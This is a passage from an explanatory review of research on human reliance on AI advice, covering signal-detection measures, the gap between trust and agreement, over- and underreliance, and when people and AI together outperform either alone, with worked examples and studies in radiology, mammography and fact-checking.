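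This advice can reverse when some errors do more harm than others. In the 100-task example, the AI is right in 36 disagreements and the person in six. If losing one of the person's six right answers does six times as much harm as gaining one of the AI's 36 does good, $k\,n_H$ equals $n_{AI}$ and the best bias is zero. If it does more harm than that, the person should be reluctant to follow the AI, even though the AI is right 90% of the time. Rare but very harmful errors can therefore justify caution without an outcome standard, provided that someone quantifies the harm.

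Berger and colleagues' datasets show both kinds of problem. On the hotel reviews, people had low sensitivity and followed the far more accurate AI too little, so they could have improved just by accepting more of its advice. This fits Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the same experiment. On the book reviews, people and the AI were each right more than 80% of the time and the bias was already near neutral, so only getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice would have helped much.

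### Where the two methods can disagree

Guo and colleagues' method needs the person's own answer, the AI's answer, the truth, the payoffs, and a description of each case from which to estimate what a rational person could have known. It measures the loss in right answers or money and makes no assumptions about how people form impressions. Signal detection needs only the two adoption rates, although finding the best threshold also requires the numbers of disagreements and the costs. But it relies on the bell curves, and it can't show whether the cases contained enough information for anybody to do better.

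That is why the methods can describe the same behaviour so differently. The person in the 100-task example has a $d'$ of zero, the same as somebody who switches at random. If nothing about the tasks reveals who is right, that person's discrimination loss is also zero, the same as an ideal decision-maker's. The $d'$ value measures the ability the person showed, while discrimination loss measures how much of the achievable ability was missing.

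They can also disagree about what to fix. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse held in about 13. These 34 disagreements can be scored in four ways, assuming for simplicity that the adoption rates apply to all of them:

| Discrimination | Willingness to follow | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | As observed | 17.5 |
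| As observed | Best threshold | 21.5 |
| Perfect | As observed | 22.7 |
| Perfect | Ideal | 34 |

With a benchmark that assumes perfect knowledge, Guo and colleagues' method attributes 11.3 of the 16.5 missing answers to following the AI too little (reliance loss) and 5.2 to poor discrimination. The first figure overstates the case for encouraging people to follow the AI more, because with their actual sensitivity they would gain only about four answers from the best threshold, hardly more than the 3.5 from always following the AI. Only somebody who already knows which advice is right could recover the rest of the reliance loss. The split depends on the order of the calculation. Guo and colleagues measure reliance loss for a decision-maker with ideal discrimination. If the calculation changed people's willingness to follow the AI first, it would attribute 12.5 of the 16.5 missing answers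 to poor discrimination.

Averaging over people is a serious pitfall in signal detection. Suppose that a cautious person adopts 16% of right advice and 2% of wrong advice, while a trusting person adopts 98% and 84%. Each has a $d'$ of 1. On average, they adopt 57% of right advice and 43% of wrong advice, which gives a $d'$ of only 0.34. The figure of 0.43 comes from rates averaged over many people and datasets, so typical individuals may discriminate better than that.

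Some of those rates are also estimates. In three of the studies behind the ten datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues inferred adoption by comparing the two groups on each case. When the group with the AI agreed with it less often than the unaided group did, they recorded zero adoption. They still counted chance differences in the other direction as adoption, so this step tends to raise both rates. They also recorded zero when everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, although nobody was left to persuade, and this tends to lower both rates.

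Small samples also make $d'$ unreliable. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose using signal detection to score job candidates on how well they check an AI's work, but a short test of an accurate AI contains few errors. If a person in the 100-task example adopted 21 of the 36 right answers and none of the six wrong ones, $d'$ would be infinite. A common correction adds half a case to each count of adopted answers and one to each total, which brings $d'$ down to about 1.7. Adopting just one of the six wrong answers would reduce it to about 1.0, so six tasks are too few to tell whether this person is exceptionally or only fairly good at spotting the AI's errors.

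## How is trust related to agreement and reliance?

Trust is an expectation about the AI. Whether people follow its advice also depends on how good they think they are at the task and whether they have anyone else to ask, so someone who readily follows the advice may not trust the AI much.

### How researchers measure trust

The most direct way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used two parts of a standard one, Trust in Automation. Participants filled in one part before the task, about their general inclination to trust automated systems. They filled in the other after each set of questions, about their trust in the particular AI.

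Other questions are about what people intend to do. For example, Jones and colleagues asked students how likely they would be to follow their adviser in a real situation.

Some researchers infer trust from behaviour alone. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 245 people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Their statistical model assumes that each person is in one of three hidden "trust states", which it estimates largely from whether the person accepts or rejects each recommendation. The model predicted acceptance better than several alternatives. But the survey covered people's backgrounds but not their trust, so the hidden states could equally reflect self-doubt or fatigue. People also made only one decision per task, with the recommendation in view, so "accepting" it meant only giving the same answer as the AI.

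Raees and Papangelis call the trust people report *perceived trust* and the trust they show in their actions *demonstrated trust*. Ordinary chat logs are a poor guide to either because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they mostly don't record users' beliefs or later decisions.

### Why agreement is not trust

Calling the agreement rate "trust" assumes that agreement reflects trust, which a study has to show. In the 100-task example, the person matches the AI on 58 tasks before seeing any of its answers. If the person practised until they got 90 tasks right on their own, expected agreement would rise from 58% to 82%. A researcher who treated agreement as trust would report a large increase in trust, even though the person had never used the system.

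The switch fraction leaves out these coincidental matches, but it doesn't measure trust either, because people decide whether to switch by comparing the AI's accuracy with their own. Suppose an expert thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and puts their own accuracy at 90%, while a beginner puts the AI at 60% and themselves at 52%. The expert trusts the AI more than the beginner does, but only the beginner has reason to switch to its answer.

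Schaffer and colleagues, in an experiment that He and colleagues describe, found that people who considered themselves very familiar with the task trusted an AI assistant more than others did but relied on it less.

The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment showed the reverse. Of those whose adviser had always been wrong, 61% still followed it on the final question. Yet this group rated how likely they would be to follow it at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for an adviser that had always been right. They had felt unsure about the final question, so even a bad adviser may have seemed better than their own guess. But the question had only two options, so a student who really expected the adviser to be wrong again should have picked the other one. The students gave their ratings only after learning the correct answer, so some may have trusted the adviser more when they made the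 decision.

People may also rely on an AI because it is available, even if they distrust it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained about AI systems' errors and shallow reasoning but still relied on them. One pointed out that nobody else could help at two in the morning.

### How the terms get mixed up

For their review of measures, Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 and found 729 results. They kept 22 studies, all peer-reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with an AI and researchers measured whether reliance was appropriate. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the review covers the more careful work in the field. Confusion between agreement and reliance is probably more common elsewhere.

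The most common behavioural measures were final accuracy (16 studies) and overreliance (13). Ten studies used relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that people change to match correct advice. Many studies also included questionnaires, most often about confidence (eight), trust in automation (five) or perceived trust (four). Raees and Papangelis warn that high trust scores do not show that people rely on an AI appropriately. They also note that researchers sometimes use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably.

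Even "appropriate reliance" has several meanings. Ten of the 22 studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which classifies every task by the AI's answer and the final answer. Another ten take the view of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only tasks where the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. The remaining two ask whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. The two common views give very different results for the 100-task example:

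| | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | 75 | 21 |
| Too much reliance on the AI | 7 | 3 |
| Too little reliance on the AI | 18 | 18 |
| Not counted | 0 | 58 |

Under the traditional view, "appropriate reliance" means only that the final answer is right. The 75 tasks include 54 that the person had already got right alone, which show no sign of reliance. The review is also inconsistent about overreliance. Its table includes mistakes that the person and the AI made independently, but its formula counts only right answers that the person gave up.

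### How well do trust scores predict behaviour?

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims. A language model gave a verdict on each claim, and people could open the evidence behind it before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research. Afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its verdicts more (a correlation of 0.425) and the evidence less (−0.29). Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in use of the verdicts.

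Even this moderate correlation may overstate how much trust affects reliance. The questionnaire covers intentions as well as beliefs, so some of its questions are about the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Most participants (64%) opened all the evidence for every claim. Some may have reached their own conclusion, used the AI's verdict because it matched, and then reported more trust for the same reason.

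*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation for the same type of questionnaire, but calls the score "subjective reliance" instead of trust, which makes the finding a correlation between two measures of reliance.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found a weaker relationship in conversations with an AI. Of the kinds of trust it measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance after controlling for people's initial views. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that kind of trust scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on reliance. General attitudes toward automation seem to predict reliance even less. He and colleagues found that people who were more inclined to trust automated systems reported slightly more trust in the AI they used, but this inclination was not clearly related to how much they relied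 on it.

### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

People who can't check an AI's accuracy may judge it by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this in three randomised experiments, before chatbots were in common use. Participants read about two people on a speed date and predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own.

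In the first experiment, 301 people started with 20 cases that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. The model gave the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. It was right in 70% of them for every group, but the participants never learned this. Everyone then judged the same ten cases, which people tend to feel unsure about, and saw the same predictions from the model.

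Reliance on the model in those ten cases was higher in the group whose model had agreed with the majority most often than in the group whose model had agreed least often. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations when reliance was measured by the agreement fraction and 0.49 when it was measured by the switch fraction. Greater agreement also led people to rate the model as more accurate, competent and trustworthy, and to follow it more whether it was right or wrong.

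The three models were equally accurate but not equally useful. The majority was confidently wrong in six of the first 20 cases. The model that always gave the majority's answer repeated all six mistakes, while the model that agreed least with the majority was right in all six and made its mistakes in other cases. People relied least on that model, though it could have corrected more of their mistakes than the other two.

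Judging an AI by agreement works well when people are nearly always right about the answers they feel sure of, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. On two-option questions, someone who is right in 95% of the cases they feel sure about will match a 90% accurate AI in 86% of them and a 60% accurate AI in 59%. But someone who is right in only 40% of those cases will match the better AI less often (42%) than the worse one (48%), so the better AI would seem worse because it makes fewer of the same mistakes. This could easily happen with questions like the bat-and-ball problem, where the wrong answer feels obvious.

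Even a good judge can trust an AI too much if it is less accurate in the cases where they need help. A doctor might see an AI read every routine X-ray correctly and assume it is equally accurate on unusual ones.

In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. Those with the 80% model then relied on it more than those with the 50% model did, by 0.39 standard deviations on the agreement fraction and 0.32 on the switch fraction. How often the model had agreed with people no longer had a clear effect on their reliance. Among those with the 80% model, greater agreement still made the model seem more competent and may have slightly raised trust, but people whose model had agreed with them more did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model concluded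 that they themselves were bad at the task.

The third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, was designed to vary how sure people felt while keeping their agreement with the AI the same. Disagreeing with the AI in cases they felt sure about reduced people's reliance on it by just under 0.3 standard deviations, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed with it. This result is less certain because actual agreement differed between the groups. Lu and Yin corrected for this by excluding about a quarter of the participants, which partly undoes the random assignment.

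Newer work with language models is consistent with people using agreement in this way. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, 128 students discussed four questions they felt sure about, two of which they had got wrong, and received no feedback. An adviser that was always right agreed with their two right answers, and one that was always wrong agreed with their two wrong answers, so anyone who judged the advisers by agreement would have found them equally good. On the final question, students followed the adviser that had always been right 90% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 89% of the time.

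### People who overrate their own competence

He and colleagues studied whether people rely less on an AI when they overrate themselves. In this 2023 experiment, 249 people answered four-option logic questions in sets of six, saw advice that was right on four of the six, and could change their answers. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. The results for the first set were:

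| Estimate of own score | Final accuracy | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 70% | 50% |
| Accurate | 61% | 69% | 53% |
| Too high | 45% | 59% | 32% |

People who overrated their performance switched much less often, but average trust in the AI did not differ clearly between the three groups. He et al. conclude that overrating themselves leads people to rely too little on the AI.

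The cause may partly run the other way, with people counting as overrating themselves because they rejected advice, since the estimates concerned answers given after the advice. Suppose two people would each get two questions right alone, and each expects a final score of four. One accepts the AI's corrections on two questions and gets four right, so their estimate is accurate. The other rejects the same corrections and gets two right, so they count as overrating themselves even though they made the same estimate.

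He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial that explained their mistakes. Afterwards, among people who had misjudged their first score, the average error in estimating their own score fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. Accuracy rose slightly among those who had overrated themselves and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves. Much of this could have happened without a tutorial, because a score on six questions depends a lot on luck, and people with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to average next time. A comparison of everyone who received the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids this problem, and it showed no clear effect on accuracy or reliance.

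Better evidence comes from confidence ratings that people give before they see any advice. In each of Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, students who felt surer of an answer were less likely to give it up. After talking to the AI, 84% switched when the final question was one they felt unsure about, compared with 42% when it was one they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. But confidence was not a sign of competence. In the second experiment, students averaged 64% confidence but got only 49% of the two-option questions right, about the same as guessing.

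*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a similar pattern when people wrote plans. People who were more confident in their own planning relied less on the AI's advice, and those more confident in the AI relied on it more. The study measured reliance by how closely the submitted plan resembled the AI's. When people requested advice, 53% of their plans were more than 80% similar to the AI's, compared with 5% when they declined it. A close match between two long texts is therefore much better evidence of reliance than a match on a two-option question.

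### When agreement feeds on itself

Agreement, trust and reliance can reinforce each other. An AI that often agrees with people seems more competent to them, so they follow it more. Each time they switch to its answer, they create another match, and if they treat these new matches as further evidence of its competence, they may follow it even more. People who see the AI's answer from the start can easily lose track of which matching answers they would have reached alone.

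The evidence for this loop comes from separate experiments, and some of the loop's links are weak. Trust scores predict reliance only modestly, and Lu and Yin found that agreement mattered much less once people knew how accurate the model was. Reliance on chatbots may also start too high to grow much. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of their first disagreements with it.

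A modest increase in reliance can affect the agreement rate more than a large improvement in the AI. The table shows this for the person in the 100-task example, who is right 60% of the time when working alone. The figures hold if the person's errors are independent of the AI's and the person is as likely to switch when the AI's advice is wrong as when it is right.

| | AI accuracy | Switch fraction | Final agreement | Final accuracy |
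|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 50% | 79% | 75% |
| Better AI, same reliance | 99% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Same AI, more reliance | 90% | 70% | 87% | 81% |
| Worse AI, more reliance | 70% | 70% | 86% | 67% |

Reducing the AI's errors from ten in 100 to one in 100 raises agreement by only about one percentage point, while more frequent switching raises it by eight. A rising agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that an AI has improved. In the last row, agreement is seven percentage points higher than in the original example, although the AI makes three times as many mistakes and the person's final answers are less accurate.

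## When do a person and an AI system together beat the better of the two?

An AI that is more accurate than a person will usually improve that person's answers, even if the person can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Complementarity also requires the pair to beat the AI. In the 100-task example, advice raises the person's accuracy from 60% to 75%, but the AI alone gets 90% right.

### The break-even condition

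Suppose that the person keeps every answer that the AI shares and otherwise chooses between the two answers. The result is then settled on the 58 tasks where they agree, so any gain or loss has to come from the other 42. Let $h$ be the share of the AI's six correctable errors that the person overrides, and $f$ the share of the AI's 36 right answers in these disagreements that the person wrongly overrides. The number of right final answers is

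$$54 + 36(1-f) + 6h = 90 + 6h - 36f$$

The pair beats the AI only if more than half of the person's overrides are right, which in the example means $h > 6f$. The person there overrides half of each group and ends with 90 + 3 − 18 = 75 right answers. Even someone who caught all six errors would beat the AI only if they rejected no more than five of the 36 right answers.

Beating the better of the two is easier when they are closer in accuracy. If both are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, each is the only one who is right on 16 of every 100 tasks, and $h$ only has to be greater than $f$. The table compares four pairs with independent errors. Its last column is for a person who is fairly good at telling right advice from wrong (a $d'$ of 1.5) and overrides the AI as often as is best for someone with that ability.

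| Person alone | AI alone | Condition for beating the better party | Largest possible gain | Gain if $d'$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | $h > f$ | 16 points | 8.7 points |
| 80% | 90% | $h > 2.25f$ | 8 points | 2.9 points |
| 60% | 90% | $h > 6f$ | 6 points | 1.0 point |
| 60% | 99% | $h > 66f$ | 0.6 points | Almost none |

In both the first and the third row, at least one party is right on 96 of 100 tasks. The first pair can gain much more because neither party gets close to 96 alone. When the AI is the better party, the gain cannot exceed the AI's error rate, so the possible gain shrinks as AI systems improve.

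Shared errors reduce the possible gain further. If the person makes every mistake the AI makes, the person can't correct any of them. Accuracy is then $90 - 30f$, and the best policy is never to override.

### One rate of following, many possible accuracies

How often a person follows an AI is weak evidence of whether the two together do better than either would alone. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to approve or reject 12 loan applications with the help of an AI that was right on eight. Someone who follows the AI on eight applications and overrides it on four gets all 12 right if the overrides correct the AI's four errors, but only four right if they all replace correct recommendations. Following the AI two-thirds of the time can therefore result in an accuracy anywhere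 from 33% to 100%.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general rule for tasks with two options. If an AI has accuracy $q$ and a person follows it on a share $A$ of tasks, final accuracy must lie in the range

$$|A + q - 1| \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - |A - q|$$

With a 90% accurate AI and the 79% final agreement from the 100-task example, the pair's accuracy must be between 69% and 89%, which is worse than the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that this happens whenever the agreement rate $A$ is below $2q - 1$, where $q$ is the AI's accuracy. That limit is 80% for a 90% accurate AI and 98% for a 99% accurate one. A person who rejects more than two in every 100 answers from the 99% accurate AI is therefore certain to lower accuracy.

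Following the AI more often than this makes complementarity possible but doesn't show that it occurred. If people follow the 90% accurate AI 85% of the time, their final accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Attempts to help people can also raise the rate by leading them to follow more wrong advice. In a pilot study by Jakubik and colleagues, participants tended to follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong, if they were shown the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each choice. This result is preliminary.

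### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper defines *synergy* as the performance of the two together minus that of the better one alone. It reports synergy as Hedges' $g$, which divides a difference in average scores by the standard deviation of the scores and corrects for small samples.

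On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a synergy of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The AI still usually helped people, with the combination outperforming people alone by 0.64.

The result depended on which party was better. Synergy was 0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same interface and the same AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is four points below the AI's own score. If errors were independent, at least one party was right on about 95% of the bird photographs, so the 90% is close to the best possible.

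Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. People's tendency to keep their own answers is a simpler cause that probably contributes, since the person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. This tendency does little harm when the person is better than the AI, but a lot when the AI is better. In the ten datasets from *Beyond AI advice*, people adopted 34% of the AI's correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice. At those rates, a person and an AI who are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, would reach 82% together, which is better than either alone. If the AI improved to 90% and the person adopted its advice at the same rates, the pair would reach 84.5%, which is better than before but more than five points worse than the AI alone.

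Synergy also varied with the kind of task, from −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options to 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 results and the true value could be zero, but the difference between the two figures is statistically significant. Synergy did not clearly depend on whether the AI gave explanations or showed its confidence.

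In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 tasks and no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten papers had conditions with such feedback. Synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger among studies where the AI explained its answers, with synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

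The figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those studies may have caused the difference. Feedback could still matter, since people plausibly need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations to believe, but many real users, including judges and doctors, get little of it.

Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The earlier analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

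The automated method may have introduced errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so more than 90% can't show whether people and AI together did better than either alone. Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers could not tell whether the division of labour was the cause.

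Some individual experiments do find complementarity with chatbots. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o answered 71% of questions correctly by itself, and people working with it did better. On the questions GPT-4o had failed alone, people also did better with its help than without it. Copying those wrong answers could not have produced this improvement. A conversation can supply a fact or method that helps the person find an answer neither had at the start, which the break-even formula doesn't account for. Part of the improvement may also have come from GPT-4o correctly answering questions on another attempt. GPT-4o made many more errors than current models, so people had more to correct.

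### A benefit without an AI-only comparison

Even a large, careful trial can leave it unclear whether a person and an AI system together beat the better of the two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

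This is strong evidence that AI support improved on standard screening. But the trial had no group in which the AI alone decided which women to call back. If the AI alone would have found 75% of the cancers with as few false alarms, the radiologists and the AI together beat the better of the two. If it would have found 85%, some women missed an early diagnosis because radiologists were involved. The published comparison fits both possibilities. A screening programme choosing between two radiologists and AI-supported radiologists doesn't need to know which is true, but one considering whether to let the AI read some mammograms alone does.

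### How much two sets of answers can offer

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) gives two reasons why a person and an AI system together may not beat the better of the two. Combining their answers may offer no improvement, because one is far more accurate or both make the same mistakes. Or an improvement may be possible, but the person may not achieve it. Researchers can find out which reason applies by collecting the person's and the AI's answers separately, combining them statistically, and comparing the result with the decisions the person makes with the AI's help.

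Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, identify two differences that could let a person and an AI together beat the better of the two, one in information and one in skill. A doctor who has examined a patient has information that an AI reading only the scan lacks. Even when both see only the scan, they can complement each other if each reads some kinds of scan better than the other does.

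Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured what unequal skill can offer. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence, and ran five image-recognition systems on the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the separate answers in pairs. In the model, each party has evidence of some strength for the right category, $a_H$ for the person and $a_M$ for the AI, measured in standard deviations. The correlation $\rho$ between the two parties' evidence shows how far they are responding to the same things. The strength of the combined evidence is

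$$r = \sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\, a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

For a choice between two options, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 88% for a person and an AI who are each 80% accurate if their evidence is uncorrelated, and 85% at a correlation of 0.33, which is roughly what the experiment found. At that correlation, the same person would raise a 90% accurate AI to only about 91%, and a 60% accurate person would raise it by only 0.2 percentage points. These figures assume that the two parties' evidence is combined ideally, which a person deciding alone is unlikely to achieve.

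Steyvers and colleagues defined complementarity more strictly than usual. A person paired with an AI had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of AI systems, which makes sense for an organisation that could buy a second AI instead of hiring somebody. The correlation in evidence was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two AI systems, but only about 0.4 between a person and an AI. A person was therefore often a better second opinion for an AI than another AI was, even when the person was less accurate.

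This advantage disappears if the accuracy gap is too wide. In a choice between two options, a person who is 75% accurate is a better partner for an AI than a second AI as accurate as the first only if the AIs' accuracy is below about 83%. This limit assumes the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used to map their results. If the person's evidence were uncorrelated with the AI's, the limit would rise to about 95%. A less accurate person can still be useful, provided they notice different things from the AI.

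Much of the benefit came from knowing how sure each party was, because confidence is often the only clue to which of two conflicting answers is better. On the most distorted photographs, the combined answers were right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.1% without the AI's confidence, and to 63.6% with neither party's confidence and no correction for each party's habitual mistakes.

An AI system can help people more without becoming more accurate, if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) compared AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence did this. With the systems whose confidence was more informative, people were more likely to beat both the AI and their own unaided accuracy, and by a larger margin.

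### Radiologists who knew more than the AI

A person and an AI system should complement each other more easily when they have different information, as they often do in radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but used only the image. For some cases, the radiologists also received the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This history can resolve ambiguities in the image. For instance, a cloudy area is probably pus if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

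The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the patient's history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. They judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own assessments would have beaten 86% of them, so the two could have complemented each other.

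The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The AI's predictions brought no clear improvement, although the radiologists moved their own estimates towards them. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

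Information should not make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combined the two sources:

$$\text{final log-odds} = b \times \text{evidence from the AI} + d \times \text{own log-odds}$$

A rational radiologist would have $b = d = 1$ and count only evidence from the AI that her own reading did not already include. The best-fitting model had $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.87$, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. When the AI's prediction by itself should have led them to multiply the odds of a condition by ten, they multiplied them by less than two.

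Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because moving an estimate slightly in the right direction still improves it. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both were looking at the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to put the chance at 60%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. A radiologist who treats this as separate evidence becomes more suspicious, since 30% is well above the usual 10%. But if the AI's estimate is normally much higher when such a shadow is a sign of the condition, its 30% is a reason to be less suspicious.

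The researchers estimate that radiologists updated in the wrong direction like this in about a fifth of assessments. In these cases, their error, the gap between the probability they stated and the specialists' verdict, rose by 0.04. In about a quarter of assessments, they moved in the right direction without going too far, and their error fell by 0.11. In the rest, they moved in the right direction but may have gone too far, and their error rose by 0.03. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost cancel out, which explains how an accurate AI could influence radiologists without improving their average performance.

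The AI in this experiment was an academic system from 2019, so we can infer little from the study about the accuracy of current ones. The problem of overlapping evidence doesn't depend on the AI's age, but the radiologists' advantage may not last, because it came partly from clinical notes that the AI had not been trained to use.

### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

When people are bad at combining an AI's answers with their own, it may be better to have the person decide some cases alone and the AI decide the others. In the radiology data, Agarwal and colleagues found that most cases were best decided by either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

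Two of the researchers later tested this idea directly, on a different task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, earned money for right answers and learned the correct answer after each statement. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers used a first experiment with 1,501 people to predict which arrangements would work best, then compared five of them in a second experiment.

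| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's assessment of every statement | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's assessment of every statement helped them, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Having the AI judge the statements it was confident about and people judge the rest beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, its answer was no better than a coin toss, while people were right about 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had accepted its answer. Showing people the AI's assessments of the statements left to them added almost nothing.

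Unlike the radiologists, these participants gave the AI's assessments roughly the right weight but were too sure of what they had found out themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the remaining neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. That explanation is a guess based on two experiments with different tasks and AI systems, but the estimates do show that telling people to trust the AI more will not always address the cause of the problem.

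The researchers also estimated the results for a newer AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, by applying the first experiment's results to its assessments. Sol alone matched the answer key on 86.4% of statements. People who saw its assessment of every statement would match the key on about 83%. The best division of statements between people and Sol would still give people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it would improve on Sol alone by only 0.4 percentage points.

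Even that gain may not be real. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key. If the same proportion held for all of them, Sol would be wrong on about 5% of statements rather than almost 14%. The error rate due to the key would then be many times larger than the gain people seem to add.
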